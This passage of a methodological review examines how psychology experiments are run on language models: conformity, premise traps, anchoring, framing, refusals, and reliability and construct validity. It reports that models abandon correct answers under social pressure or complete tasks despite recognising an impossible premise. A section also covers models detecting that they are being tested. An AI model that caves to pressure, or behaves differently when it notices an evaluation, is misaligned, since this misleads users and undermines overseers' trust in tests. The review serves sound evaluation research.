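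The published hard-fail rates probably include the CoT Hijacked cases, despite the definition of a hard fail. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, complied after noticing it in 13.5% and failed hard in 31.1%, for a total of 99.4%. The compliance index implies that 12% of cases were CoT Hijacked, and counting these separately would bring the total above 100%. If the hard-fail rate does include them, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the task without ever noticing the problem in about 19% of cases.

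### Salience or an unquestioned premise

The name SaliTrap implies that the numbers cause the failures. The main evidence is that models avoided fewer traps in requests with more numbers, both overall and within each of the four types of trap. But these were different requests, and those with more numbers may also have been longer or had better-hidden problems. To show that a number causes failures, a researcher has to add it to a request and leave the rest unchanged.

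Wu and colleagues give a mathematical model in which each added number multiplies the odds of recognising the trap by e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the number's pull and cannot be negative. In this model, adding numbers can therefore never improve those odds. The researchers say this conclusion depends on their assumptions, so it does not replace the missing comparison.

They also tested whether the models had the relevant knowledge by retrying the Sycophantic Compliance cases of four models with three new prompts. One added a hint that the task might be impossible, another revealed that the question was a trap, and the last removed the task and asked only whether the key statement was feasible. The table shows how many cases became a Strict Pass.

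| New prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Trap revealed | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Statement alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. This result is less impressive because they chose only cases in which the model had already identified the problem once. Hard Fail cases, where the knowledge might be missing, would be a stronger test. The statements were also all impossible, so a model that called everything infeasible would have scored 100%. Including feasible statements would rule this out.

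Short instructions also helped on the full benchmark. The most effective one told the model to check whether the tools and conditions met the task's basic requirements, and to stop if not. It raised avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% in GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.1's hard-fail rate fell from 27.1% to 0.4%. Most of its remaining responses, about 42% of the total, presumably mentioned the problem and then completed the task.

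As with conformity, an intervention that reduces one error can increase the opposite one. A model told to look for impossible premises might reject unusual but feasible requests. Testing it with the same instructions on feasible tasks would show how often this happens.

The instructions and the hint prevented many of the failures, even though every number stayed in place. This fits the idea that models often fail to question what a user takes for granted, whether or not the request contains numbers. Salience may still contribute, because an instruction to check the premise could also help a model overcome a distraction.

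Removing only the numbers would separate the two explanations. One version of the token request would keep the numbers, and another would ask only how to pay for groceries with amusement-park tokens. Suppose a model identifies the problem in 50% of requests with numbers and 80% of those without. The numbers then account for 30 percentage points of the failures, and the other 20 points are failures to question the premise that occur even without numbers. If the rate is 50% in both versions, the numbers have no effect. Equivalent requests that replace the tokens with the supermarket's own gift vouchers would check that the model still helps when the plan can work.

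### When prominence improves a judgement

An emphasis effect is an error only if it moves a cue's weight away from the correct value. If capitals raise a cue's influence from 1.0 to 1.6 times its proper weight, they cause overweighting. If they raise it from 0.3 to 0.9 times, they correct most of the underweighting. The emphasis effect is the same size in both cases, so researchers should also report the cue's weight without emphasis.

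Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, found an example of improvement. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Each language model rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The researchers then used a model of rational inference to predict the quality rating from the other two. For instance, someone who distrusts a well-paid speaker should give less weight to the speaker's praise.

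The three models' judgements had correlated with such predictions at 0.85 to 0.91 in short, controlled scenarios, but the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 with the real advertisements. The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's motives, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and eight of the rises were statistically significant. The largest rise was from −0.01 to 0.31.

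Even a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the quality ratings, so the models still made little use of the motives. The added sentence was also an instruction that implied motives were relevant, so prominence alone does not explain its effect. The study compared each model's ratings with one another, so it shows that the ratings became more consistent, but not that they became more accurate judgements of the products.

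*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) comes closer to changing only prominence. It gave three Qwen models 500 invented situations, each with facts about where the evidence came from and how reliable its sources had been. In one condition the prompt restated these facts at the point of decision, while in a control it added irrelevant text of the same length. The researchers measured influence by swapping the histories of two sources, so that a general preference for one answer would not count as influence. Histories that had barely mattered in the original account could affect the decision once the prompt restated them. Presenting the facts as a ledger instead of in prose also increased the influence of whether reports had separate origins, by 9.4 and 10.6 percentage points in the two larger models.

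## How experiments designed for people fail on models

An experiment designed for people can fail on a language model. Asch's subjects did not know what his experiment was about, but a model may have learned from many descriptions of it, including the results. Unlike human participants, models are also trained to decline some requests, and a hundred runs of one model can all give the same answer.

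| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the experiment | The effect appears or grows when the prompt names the experiment |
| The model has read the published result | The effect shrinks when invented content replaces the textbook material |
| The model refuses more in some conditions | The conditions have different numbers of usable answers |
| The model's answers do not vary | Nearly all replies in a condition are identical |

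### The design of PsyAgentBench

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a preprint first posted in August, describes a benchmark called PsyAgentBench that reruns classic experiments on language models. Each experiment has 12 versions, which combine three choices:

- **Name.** The system message either names the experiment, for instance as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presents the same task as routine work.
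- **Content.** The task uses either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. Matching strings of symbols replaces matching lines, for example.
- **Persona.** The prompt gives the model no personality, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

Bose completed five experiments this way. The conformity experiment tested three open models, but the other four used only gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so the differences between experiments may be specific to that model.

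### Conformity that depends on the name

In the conformity experiment, five scripted participants give the same wrong answer before the model answers. Without a persona, the models followed them at these rates:

| Model | Content | Unnamed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented | 0.0% | 0.0% |
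| gpt-oss-120B | Textbook | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented | 0.0% | 39.2% |

Each rate comes from 120 trials. For a rate of zero, Bose gives an upper limit of 3.1%, but the true limit is higher because the trials repeat a small set of items.

When gpt-oss-120B followed the group, its replies stated the correct answer before choosing the group's, so it had not misjudged the lines. It may have recognised the experiment and behaved as a participant is supposed to. Or the name "conformity experiment" may have worked as an instruction, since it indicates the behaviour the researcher has in mind. The model was probably not reproducing Asch's published figure, because its conformity rate of 83.3% was more than twice the 36.8% he reported.

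Bose has not yet run the tests that would distinguish between these readings. One would mislabel the task, for example as an anchoring study, to see whether the model still follows the group. Another would call it "Asch's line study", which identifies the experiment without using the word "conformity".

### Why 0% and 66.5% can both be right

Hu and Qu found that models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when the prompt asserted a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. The prompts did not name an experiment either, so recognition of a famous study is unlikely to explain that rate.

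Differences between models can't explain the whole gap, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. The model abandoned a substantial share of its correct answers in Hu and Qu's test even when no speaker was named, but it followed the group in 0% of Bose's unnamed textbook trials.

The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Bose described the lines in text, and one reply describes the correct line as "15 units", so a model can apparently find the answer by comparing numbers in the prompt. Hu and Qu asked knowledge and reasoning questions, whose answers are not in the prompt, and pushed the wrong option that the model rated most plausible. Certainty also matters, since Hu and Qu's rate rose to 77.3% on questions where the model's first answer had a probability below 0.9. *Position Matters More Than Channel* cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that models rarely follow wrong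 peers on factual questions they can already answer and almost always follow them on questions nobody can answer.

The prompts also differ. Hu and Qu asked each question twice, and asking again changes some answers by itself. Bose's models answered once, after reading the group's answers.

The same model can look independent on one task and suggestible on another. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate political statements, see other people's ratings and rate the statements again. In 11 models, including gpt-oss-120B, the changes followed the gap between the model's first rating and the others' average more closely than people's changes did. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since a first rating that is high by chance will usually be above the others' average too. Having the models rate the statements again without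 seeing other ratings would show how much of the change is due to chance.

### Anchoring, framing and sunk costs

In an anchoring experiment, participants consider an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity, and their estimates usually move toward that number. The anchoring index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the number does. People score about 0.49.

On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had an anchoring score of 0 with every persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. On questions about invented quantities, it scored between 0.90 and 1.01. The anchor was the only number available for those questions, so a high score isn't good evidence of bias. If someone asks whether the harvest of an unknown crop is more or less than 4,000 tonnes, 4,000 is a sensible guess. Bose suggests using questions on which the model has partial knowledge,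 where people still anchor. Telling the model that the number was drawn at random would also help, because the number would then carry no information.

The framing experiment offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. The effect is the share choosing the certain outcome under the gain description minus the share choosing it under the loss description, which is about 0.50 in people. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B gave these results:

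| Content | Unnamed | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease outbreak | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented logistics failure | 0.019 | 0.787 |

If the model were repeating a remembered figure, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem than on the new story. It was smaller, so exact recall is unlikely. The model could still have learned what framing experiments generally show and applied that to the new story. There was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 0.619 and 0.787 could also come from some detail of the two stories.

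The sunk-cost experiment tests whether people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. In people, the earlier spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, the difference never exceeded 1.9 points in any version. But the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that follows this statement will abandon the project whether or not money has already been spent. A problem with a less obvious answer would be a better test of whether earlier spending matters.

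### What a persona changes

The agreeable persona made conformity more common in all three models when the prompt also named the experiment. In Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose to 46.2% on the textbook lines but only 3.8% on the invented symbols, as one would expect if the model associated the behaviour with that particular experiment. In gpt-oss-120B, the rates were 96.7% on the lines and 85.8% on the symbols, so whatever produced the behaviour carried over to new material.

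The two tasks were not equally hard for every model. The Llama models made errors on up to 10% of the symbol questions when they answered alone, while gpt-oss-120B made almost none. Harder questions usually increase conformity, so difficulty probably does not explain Llama's drop, but the uneven difficulty makes the models harder to compare.

The personas are also close to instructions. Telling a model that it values group harmony gives it a reason to agree with the group, and telling it that it is comfortable disagreeing gives it permission not to. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models. Bose therefore treats these results as effects of two sentences rather than as evidence about agreeableness.

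A persona can even determine the answer almost entirely. In another experiment, a peer made a burdensome request of the model, sometimes after doing it a favour. The agreeable version of gpt-oss-120B complied 100% of the time and the disagreeable version almost never, with or without the favour. Neither version could therefore be used to test whether favours matter, and Bose left the experiment out of the main results.

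### Checking whether the model has read the result

Researchers have direct evidence that models know the material of psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a requested score.

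The simplest way to check whether a model may have seen an experiment in training is to ask it for the result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and asks for the effect size. An answer within 0.05 of the published value counts as a sign of possible contamination, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation).

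Lucky guesses can also fall within that range. If published effects and random guesses were both spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 10% of the guesses would count as contaminated. Running the check on studies published after the model's training data ends would show the actual rate of lucky guesses.

Rewording a study's material is a weaker check than writing new material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that paraphrasing can defeat memory for exact wording, but only new material can expose knowledge spread across many texts. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased two classic studies and separately removed identifying names. Four models' average agreement with the human results fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. Memory for exact wording therefore explains little of that agreement, but the models could still have known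 the findings.

Liu and colleagues also asked two models to identify each study. In the table, agreement is the estimated probability that the model and human data support the same conclusion about whether the effect exists.

| Study | Model | Identified the study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of side effects | DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 |
| Judgements of side effects | gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 |
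| Trust game | DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 0.293 |
| Trust game | gpt-oss-120B | 65% | 0.353 |

Models sometimes reproduced a study's result without being able to name the study, and being able to name it did not guarantee that they would reproduce the result. But a model, like a person, can learn a finding without learning where it came from, so failure to name a study does not show that its result was absent from the model's training data.

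### Refusals that differ between conditions

In a minimal-group experiment, researchers assign participants to one of two groups on a trivial basis, such as a coin toss, and then ask them to divide points between members of the two groups. People tend to favour their own group, and the difference between what they give the two groups is about 35% of the total. When Bose ran this experiment on gpt-oss-120B, the model often refused to divide the points.

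| Version | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups, unnamed | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook groups, named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented groups, unnamed | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented groups, named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

With no persona, naming the experiment made the model refuse more often for the textbook groups and less often for the invented ones. Bose suggests that the name led the model to treat the invented case as a harmless exercise.

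Refusals can create or hide an effect when they replace some kinds of answer more often than others. Suppose that 40 of 100 replies would have favoured the model's own group by 0.5 and the other 60 would have been fair, for an average of 0.20. If 24 of the biased replies become refusals, the average of the remaining 76 is 0.11. If 24 of the fair replies become refusals instead, it is 0.26. The refusal rate is 24% in both cases, and the remaining answers don't show which case occurred.

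A researcher can calculate how much the missing replies could change the average. In the named textbook version without a persona, the model refused 23.8% of the time, and its other replies favoured its own group by about 0.22. If every refusal had instead given all the points to one group, the overall average would be between −0.07 (all to the other group) and 0.41 (all to its own). This is a worst-case range, but it includes both no favouritism and more favouritism than people show.

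Refusals are also easy to miss. Bose's program at first recorded them as unreadable answers because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model wrote curly ones.

### Answers that do not vary

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of experiments from Cao and colleagues (2019). In one, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimate how likely each is to be the doctor, learn that one of them recently performed surgery, and estimate again. They also estimate what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, which gives the likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule.

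In 99–100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so under Bayes' rule the person who performed surgery is certain to be the doctor, whatever the model believed before. The update ratio has no usable value because the prescribed change in log-odds is also infinite. This is a ceiling effect, in which the answers reach the end of the scale, and the task no longer tests how a model combines a prior with evidence. Cao and colleagues had also used CPR as evidence, which would have been a better test for the models because both doctors and nurses perform it.

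The order of the questions also affected Claude's estimates. When Claude estimated the shares first, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%, but the median was 95% when it estimated them last.

Cao and colleagues also described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and asked people to rate someone who considered the man more likely to be a doctor. Participants rated this person poorly, although they had reasoned similarly in their own estimates. Vitali and Banaji found that models rated the person even lower, and they call this hypocrisy. The models' 0% estimates suggest another explanation. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman must both be doctors, and the person is wrong to consider the man more likely to be one. A low rating for accuracy would then fit the models' own estimates, though it would not settle whether the person was unfair.

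On two of the four rating scales, fairness and justness, Claude gave the lowest score of 1 in all 840 conversations of the main experiment. The researchers had planned t-tests, which compare a mean with a reference value, here the midpoint of 4:

t = (mean − 4) / (standard deviation / √n)

When a model gives the same rating every time, the standard deviation is 0, and statistics that divide by the standard deviation or variance are undefined. These include correlations and Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently several questions measure the same thing. Vitali and Banaji switched to rank-based tests and left out the results that were still undefined. A sign test, which only counts ratings above and below 4, would still give a tiny p-value, but 840 identical replies may show little more than that the model has one fixed response to the prompt.

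When ratings vary very little, standardised effect sizes can be calculated but can also mislead. In a pilot study, the standard deviation of the combined rating was 1.41 for people, 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Claude. A difference of 0.2 rating points would therefore give a Cohen's d of 0.14 in people, 0.6 in GPT-4o and 10 in Claude. Comparisons between people and models should use the original rating points, because a difference too small to matter can produce a very large Cohen's d.

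Some experiments depend on differences between participants. In the false-consensus experiment, people estimate how many others share their opinion, and researchers compare these estimates with the actual share. When Bose used repeated runs of one model as the population, the actual share was close to 0% or 100%, while the model's estimates stayed near a modest majority. The model appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, whereas people tend to overestimate it. Comparing the model's estimates with an outside population would avoid this problem.

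Giving models personas does not reliably restore the missing variety. Proma and colleagues gave models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 real people and raised the temperature to 1.2. The spread of first ratings still differed significantly from the human spread in 10 of the 12 models. The correlation between a model's ratings and those of the people it imitated was at most 0.31.

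### Models that notice they are being tested

A model may recognise that it is being tested without knowing which experiment it is in. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use, and asked the models to tell them apart. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.50. For each of the three closed-model developers, the newest model scored highest, so later models may do better still.

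These scores measure whether models can identify a test when asked. They don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues note that counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one, because it can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

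The evidence on behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

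The main danger in comparing two prompts is that one looks more like a test than the other. A prompt in which six strangers all give the same wrong answer may look staged, while the same question alone may not. If both prompts look equally artificial, the comparison is safer, but the result may still not apply to ordinary use.

### Checks before data collection

A small pilot can reveal most of these problems before the main run. The numbers below are rules of thumb.

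1. **Look at the spread.** Run each condition about 20 times on several items. If nearly all replies are identical, choose less obvious questions or record option probabilities. Base the sample size on the pilot's variation, not on the human study's.
2. **Read every unusable reply.** Count refusals separately from formatting errors in each condition. If refusal rates differ by more than a few points, reword the task or report the range of results that the missing replies allow.
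3. **Vary the name.** Leave the experiment's name and technical terms out of the main prompt. Add one condition with the right name and one with a wrong name.
4. **Test for knowledge of the study.** In fresh conversations, show the model the materials without the results and ask it to identify the study and predict the outcome. *CogGym* (2026) describes a recognition check of this kind on 175 experiments from 59 papers.
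5. **Write new material of equal difficulty.** Use several invented scenarios, and confirm that the model answers them as accurately as the textbook ones when it is alone.
6. **Run the task without a persona first.** If the study needs personas, check that the persona does not already push answers to 0% or 100% in the control condition.
7. **Compare how artificial the prompts look.** Ask the model in separate conversations whether each prompt comes from a test. If the answers differ between conditions, revise the more artificial prompt before collecting the main data.

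## Checking that a measure is reliable and measures the intended construct

An experiment can pass every pilot check and still produce a poor measure. Reliability is the consistency of a measure, and it is low if scores change when the test is reworded slightly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct. A stable score may still have low construct validity because it reflects something other than the construct it is named after.

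Surprise, conformity and salience are hard to tell apart because one manipulation can produce all three. For example, a prompt might include six lines in which peers choose the same wrong answer. Those lines contradict the model's own answer, express a group's opinion, and make one option letter prominent by repeating it. A researcher could use this prompt to score surprise, conformity and overweighting of prominent text, and the three scores would probably correlate across models, but only because they came from the same prompt.

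### Reliability

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms of reliability. Test-retest reliability is high if the same prompts give similar scores on another occasion. Parallel-forms reliability is high if equivalent wordings give similar scores. Internal consistency is high if items that should measure the same construct agree with one another. Established human questionnaires commonly have reliability scores of 0.70 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

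At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its test-retest reliability is close to perfect, but this shows only that the computation is repeatable. Parallel forms, which put the same item in equivalent wordings, are a harder test. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared the two kinds of reliability. Eight models made a two-way choice about each statement in a set, in five equivalent wordings. The choice changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

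Some of those changes would have happened without rewording. On a matched subset of 320 combinations, 10.5% of choices changed across three different wordings and 6.3% changed across three identical requests. Wording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5. The effect on overall scores was larger than this suggests. Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 points between wordings, and Claude's rank varied from third to sixth.

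Averaging over wordings improves reliability. If one wording has a reliability of r, the average of k wordings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A reliability of 0.5 with one wording becomes 0.83 with five. The formula assumes that wordings differ only by random noise, which may be false. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that nearly identical prompts strengthened some of a model's biases and weakened others, usually for no obvious reason. When this happens, the average depends on which wordings the researcher included.

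In longer exchanges, the conversation itself can be the main source of noise. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses one model to play a user who argues with the model under test, and a judge model to give a verdict. The researchers replayed 300 set-ups with eight different models as the user. All eight verdicts agreed in only 45.4% of the 280 set-ups that had a complete set. But repeated conversations with the same user model also produced disagreement, and changing the user model added only about 6 points to it. Running each conversation several times would therefore reduce this noise more than finding a better simulated user.

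Measures with good controls have a problem of their own, because a difference between two rates is usually less reliable than either rate. In the source increment, for instance, subtracting the no-source rate removes much of what distinguishes the models and keeps the noise in both rates. When the two rates have a similar spread, the reliability of their difference is:

(average reliability − correlation between the rates) / (1 − correlation between the rates)

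Across Hu and Qu's six models, the no-source and expert-panel rates correlate at about 0.76. If each rate had a reliability of 0.90, the source increment, which is the difference between them, would have a reliability of (0.90 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.58. The increment measures social influence better than either rate does, but it ranks models less reliably unless the researcher collects more data.

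All these coefficients describe a set of models. For a single model, the spread of the effect between wordings and questions takes their place.

### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different measure of the same construct. It has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures of other constructs, and predictive validity if it forecasts relevant behaviour outside the test. For the three constructs, the evidence might look like this:

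| Evidence | Surprise | Conformity | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Models that overreact to test reports also overreact to an adviser of known accuracy | Models that follow peers in a quiz also follow them in a vote | Models that overweight capitals also overweight headings |
| Discriminant | Overreaction is unrelated to how often models follow prominent but irrelevant text | The effect of naming a speaker is unrelated to how often models follow unattributed text | The effect of capitals is unrelated to how far models follow the same text in plain type |
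| Predictive | The model abandons a sound plan after one unreliable tool result | The model drops a correct answer in a live discussion with other models | The model repeats a false claim from a retrieved document more often when the claim is a heading |

Many published tests of language models lack such evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 specialists then coded each one. Their main findings were:

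- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity.
- 35.2% compared their results with a benchmark for a similar ability, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most common subject was reasoning, for which many tests already exist. Conformity has fewer established measures, so someone who introduces a new test of it also has to build a second measure to compare it with.

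### A matrix of constructs by methods

Researchers can use what psychologists call a multitrait-multimethod matrix to check whether scores correlate because of the constructs or because of a shared method. They measure every construct in at least two ways that have as little in common as possible, then correlate all the scores across models.

Suppose a researcher scores 40 models on surprise, conformity and emphasis, using two methods. The first method takes all three scores from the model's response to a block of wrong peer answers. Surprise is how far the model's confidence in its first answer falls, conformity is how often it switches to the peers' option, and emphasis is how much more often it switches when the block is in capitals. The second method uses three unrelated tasks, one for each score. Surprise is how much the model updates after seeing test reports of known accuracy. Conformity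 is how much more often it votes with its colleagues when the ballot is named rather than secret. Emphasis is how much its response changes when the capitals are moved from one of two equally reliable results to the other.

The correlations in this table are invented, with reliabilities in bold:

| | Surprise, block | Conformity, block | Emphasis, block | Surprise, separate | Conformity, separate | Emphasis, separate |
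|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, block | **0.80** | | | | | |
| Conformity, block | 0.62 | **0.85** | | | | |
| Emphasis, block | 0.51 | 0.57 | **0.70** | | | |
| Surprise, separate | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 | **0.75** | | |
| Conformity, separate | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.15 | **0.70** | |
| Emphasis, separate | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 | **0.80** |

Two measures of the same construct correlate at 0.24 on average (0.24, 0.21 and 0.26), while measures of different constructs from the same block correlate at 0.57 (0.62, 0.51 and 0.57). If the scores measured their intended constructs, the first average would be clearly higher than the second. Instead, a model's conformity score on the block predicts its surprise score on the block much better than it predicts conformity in a vote. All three block scores therefore mainly measure how the model responds to the block.

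The high reliabilities would not have revealed the problem. A second method that changed only the readout, such as using sampled answers instead of option probabilities, would not have revealed it either, because the peers' lines would still be in every prompt.

A language model's scores on a personality questionnaire can reflect the method of measurement more than the construct. Many questionnaires include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". A talkative model would rate the first high and the second low. If a model rates both at 4 out of 5, its ratings reflect a preference for high numbers, which is a form of response bias, the tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question.

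*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) estimated trait and response bias separately for the Big Five personality traits. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Most of the variation in models' personality scores therefore came from how they used the answer scale. In 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the bias shrank only slightly with size, and none of the correlations between size and bias was statistically significant.

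### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Noise in two measures lowers the correlation between them. Discriminant validity can therefore look good merely because both measures are poor. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose conformity and emphasis scores correlate at 0.45 across models, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. Even if the two constructs were identical, measures this noisy would be expected to correlate at no more than √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The constructs would then share about two thirds of their variance, so the two scores may measure nearly the same thing.

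The answer depends on which form of reliability the researcher puts into the formula:

| Source of the reliability estimate | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts at a temperature of 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Different questions, same wording | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Different questions and wordings | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.82 |

These values are also invented, but they show why near-perfect repeatability can be misleading. The correction then has almost no effect, so the two constructs may look more distinct than they are.

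The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Scores from the same trials break this assumption, because one odd question can raise both. The observed correlation then includes shared error, so dividing it by 0.55 exaggerates the overlap. Computing each score from a separate set of questions avoids this.

With few models, the corrected figure is also very uncertain. For 40 unrelated models, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from 0.16 to 0.67. Dividing both ends by 0.55 gives a corrected interval of 0.29 to 1.22. This includes 1, the highest possible correlation, so the constructs could be anything from weakly related to identical.

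### The unit of analysis

What a correlation describes depends on the units it is computed across. If conformity and emphasis correlate across questions within one model, some questions make that model more susceptible to both. If they correlate across personas, the result describes the sentences that set up the personas. Only a correlation across models can show that models that conform more also overweight emphasis more.

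Claims about models rest on fewer observations than there are responses. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) analysed 2.8 million responses from 45 models, so a correlation between two biases across models has only 45 data points. Some of the models are distilled, meaning they learned from another model's outputs, and these include both Qwen and Llama versions. Models with a common origin are likely to behave alike, so the 45 data points may not be independent.

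*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) accounted for this dependence when it tested whether persuasive cues could get a product recommended over an established brand. Authority cues succeeded 73.3% of the time (95% interval 58.9% to 86.7%). Social proof, meaning signs that other people had chosen the product, succeeded 50.9% of the time (95% interval 33.5% to 67.5%). Treating every call to a model as independent would have made both intervals much narrower.

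Researchers can't always tell whether to count two versions of a model as one unit or two. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) checked which of 16 bias effects found in people also appeared in models. DeepSeek V3-0324 and DeepSeek V3.1 each reproduced 7, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. A single result for "DeepSeek" would be wrong for at least one version, but counting the three as unrelated models would overstate the evidence.

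Such resemblance reduces the effective number of models. Suppose the 40 models belong to eight families of five, and each score has a correlation of 0.6 between members of the same family. The effective number of models for estimating the correlation between the two scores is then roughly 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 16. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.45 would run from about −0.06 to 0.77.

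Factor analysis, which is used to explain the correlations among many scores by a few underlying factors, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Six scores have 15 correlations, each as uncertain as this one, so adding or removing one family could change the number of factors or which scores belong together.

Even a stable factor may have an uninteresting cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied factor models to benchmark results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The standard approach produced a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. Kearns therefore proposed a statistical model in which size helps determine a system's capabilities and the capabilities determine its scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted results on unfamiliar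 benchmarks more accurately than an approach that ignored measurement error. Better prediction doesn't prove that a researcher has named a factor correctly. The data covered abilities rather than conformity or surprise, but size could easily create a general "suggestibility" factor too.

Suppose the conformity and emphasis scores correlate at 0.45, and each correlates at −0.6 with the logarithm of model size. With size held constant, the correlation between the scores falls to (0.45 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.14. Most of the original correlation came from small models scoring high on both. Researchers should report both figures, because small models may score high on both measures for a real shared reason, such as weaker knowledge.

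Comparing models is also misleading if the test works differently in each, as when the same wrong answer is plausible to one model and absurd to another. The test needs to work the same way in every model, a property called measurement invariance in Lin's workflow.

With so few independent models, experiments within one model can provide better evidence that two constructs differ. The researcher changes something that should affect one score and checks whether the other changes too. In Bose's experiments on gpt-oss-120B, the experiment's name affected conformity and framing but not anchoring, while a persona reversed the framing effect and only slightly weakened anchoring. Bose therefore rejects a single score for susceptibility to bias, because it would average effects that respond differently to the same change. These results don't show that the effects are separate in other models.

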